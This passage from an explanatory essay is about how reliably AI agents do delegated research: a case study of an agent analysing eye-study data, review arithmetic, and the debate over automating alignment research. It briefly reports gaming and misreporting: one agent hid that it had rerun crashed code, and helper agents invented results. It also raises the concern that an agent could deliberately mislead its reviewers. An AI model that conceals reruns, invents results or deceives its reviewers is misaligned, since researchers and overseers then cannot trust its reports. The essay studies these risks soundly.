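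Hong and colleagues say that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of these outputs if an employee had submitted them, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the work is ready to delegate. They removed one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The results come from one organization with its own standards, but the pattern fits the distinction, since a person can check a basic chart against its data fairly quickly.

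### Which steps of an analysis hold up

A single analysis can contain steps of both kinds. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues tested an agent on data from a published study of treatment for macular degeneration, an eye disease. The study covered 7,802 eyes over 12 years. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and used three kinds of software. In nine of its 27 runs it only proposed research questions, in another nine it wrote and carried out its own plan, and in the other nine it followed a plan the researchers had drafted from the published study.

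| Step | What held up | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing questions | Average importance of 4.2 out of 5 | Average novelty of 3.0; six of 18 questions shared one theme |
| Writing a plan | All nine plans chose the right statistical framework | Some left important details open |
| Selecting the eyes to study | Seven of eight completed runs with the researchers' plan matched the published number | Seven of nine runs with the agent's own plan left out 184 eyes |
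| Estimating typical times to an outcome | Nearly identical in all 17 completed runs | No notable errors |
| Modeling what affects those times | Four of eight runs with the researchers' plan came close to the published estimate | The other four were 12–15% too low |
| Writing the summary | Eight of 17 were fully satisfactory | Two had clinically important errors |

Repeating the analysis would not have revealed the missing eyes. All six runs in two of the three kinds of software made the same mistake at a cutoff, the kind that confuses "more than" with "at least". The typical times were also nearly the same with and without those eyes, so agreement on the times was no evidence that the agent had selected the correct eyes.

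A good plan didn't guarantee good code. The two best plans led to the worst results, while the least specific plan led to the most accurate selection of eyes. In their own plan, the researchers told the agent to leave the number of injections out of the model and explained why, but every run that used the more complex form of the model included it.

In one run, the error inflated the model's concordance, which is how often it correctly predicts which of two cases will reach an outcome first (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The published figure was 0.749, but the agent split the data into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949 and got 0.867. The same run reported a "paradoxical" finding that eyes with better initial vision kept good vision for less time, the reverse of the published result. Wu and colleagues note that the inflated concordance could not be detected from the model's output alone.

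An agent can match a published study and still be wrong. The published analysis violated a statistical assumption and ignored that some eyes belonged to the same patient. The agent made the same omissions and didn't check the assumption on its own. When the researchers later asked for diagnostic tests, 17 of 18 runs carried out one of the standard checks. This test of the agent covers one dataset and one model, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere, but it suggests that a group should ask for each check by name.

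OpenAI's figures for its own researchers vary just as much by task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents working without human help completed an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone.

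Tasks that agents often fail can still be delegated if the failures are easy to detect. When code fails its tests, little is lost beyond the time needed to try again. But when an agent overlooks a problem in a training run, there may be no sign that anything went wrong, so that kind of task can be riskier to delegate even if agents succeed at it 79% of the time.

### Why review is the bottleneck

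Suppose agents produce 100 analyses, of which 20 are sound. A reviewer passes 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones, so 18 sound and 24 unsound analyses pass. Only 43% of the analyses that pass are sound. The 30% is invented, but it lies between the rates at which human and AI reviewers would have accepted rejected conference papers. The table shows how the results change when one assumption changes.

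| Change | Sound analyses that pass | Unsound analyses that pass | Share of passes that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 24 | 43% |
| Twice as many analyses | 36 | 48 | 43% |
| Twice the share of sound analyses | 36 | 18 | 67% |
| Reviewer passes 5% of unsound analyses | 18 | 4 | 82% |

Producing more analyses doesn't make the accepted results more trustworthy, and it doubles the work of review. Better agents would reach the same 82% with the original reviewer only if 60 of every 100 analyses were sound.

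If an ordinary review takes one hour and a strict one takes four, strictly reviewing all 100 analyses takes 400 hours. Giving all of them an ordinary review and then strictly reviewing the 42 that pass takes 268 hours. If the two reviews make independent mistakes, about 16 sound analyses and one unsound one pass both. At Gao and Xiao's prices, the agents' work would cost about $300, far less than 268 hours of expert time. In this example, the group's capacity to check analyses limits how much it can delegate.

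Where agents are already reliable, a strict review of every analysis may not be worth the effort. If 80 of the 100 analyses are sound, 92% of those that pass the ordinary review are sound.

### The dispute over delegation

OpenAI argues that delegating research to agents is already worthwhile. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. According to EconoTimes, by October the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and the median researcher would have given up 30% of their team's computing power to keep them.

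OpenAI sells such agents, and valuing its researchers' use of them at its own prices measures how much the researchers use them, not how much they benefit. The researchers' willingness to give up computing power is better evidence of benefit, although the question was hypothetical. Neither figure shows that agents could do the work without people to direct it.

*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) warns that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less, even when the results are correct. It argues that scientists who rely on AI may think they understand a subject better than they do. They may also believe they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tools.

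Their article is an argument based on earlier research, not a test of agents, but some later evidence fits it. A third of the questions in the eye study were about one theme, which followed from the most prominent yes-or-no variable in the data. External checks only partly answer the objection, because Lean can certify a proof that nobody understands. The Yang–Mills committee plans meetings to help physicists understand the new results, work that remains after the proof has passed every test.

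People disagree most sharply about delegating AI safety research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates empirical work, such as running experiments on models, from conceptual work, such as deciding whether a safety method would still hold for a much more capable system. Conceptual work is harder to evaluate because experiments and formal proofs can't settle most of it. An agent could make a persuasive mistake, or deliberately mislead its reviewers if it has aims of its own. Carlsmith still favors trying to automate alignment research, in part because automated empirical research could help people learn how to evaluate conceptual work.

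Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, had argued more optimistically in 2022 that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, so people can supervise research they couldn't have done themselves. The alignment researcher John Wentworth disagreed in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). He argued that people who don't understand a problem well can't tell good solutions from bad ones, so their own understanding limits what they can get from an agent.

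Leike's argument describes the Yang–Mills proof well, since five experts could check a theorem that they hadn't proved. Wentworth's fits conceptual safety research better, since even experienced researchers often disagreed at first about the safety proposals in *TASTE*. A mistaken safety argument could also lead a developer to release a dangerous system, and the mistake might not become visible until it was too late to correct. Conceptual safety work is therefore the riskiest kind to delegate, although agents can still look for objections to an argument that people have written.

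### Terms for a research group

Before an agent starts, a person should write down the question and the result that would count against the expected answer. For the soil carbon map, the group might decide how weak the link between clusters and researchers' training would have to be before the group dropped its claim that separate schools exist. If nobody can name such a result, the agent can still produce ideas or a draft, but its statistics shouldn't count as evidence.

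The group should also require a null run, in which the agent repeats its whole job on shuffled data, and should hide the shuffling from the agent. Software can withhold any report that lacks a null run.

Every run needs to stay on file with its prompt, code, data and random seed, including runs that crashed or gave an unwelcome answer. In one run of the eye study, the agent's code crashed, and it reported results from a corrected rerun without disclosing the rerun. The files also let a reviewer count how many analyses the agent tried. Because repeated runs can share a mistake, someone should also check a few important steps by hand, starting with which cases and variables the agent included in the model.

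Finally, the group should set aside time for review before it decides how much work to request. Instructions to double-check can help, as they did when the main agent in the shadow evaluation caught its helpers' invented results, but a person still has to judge whether the numbers are relevant to the question. If the group has 40 hours for review and carefully reviewing one analysis takes four, it should ask for ten analyses, even if a hundred would cost only a few hundred dollars.
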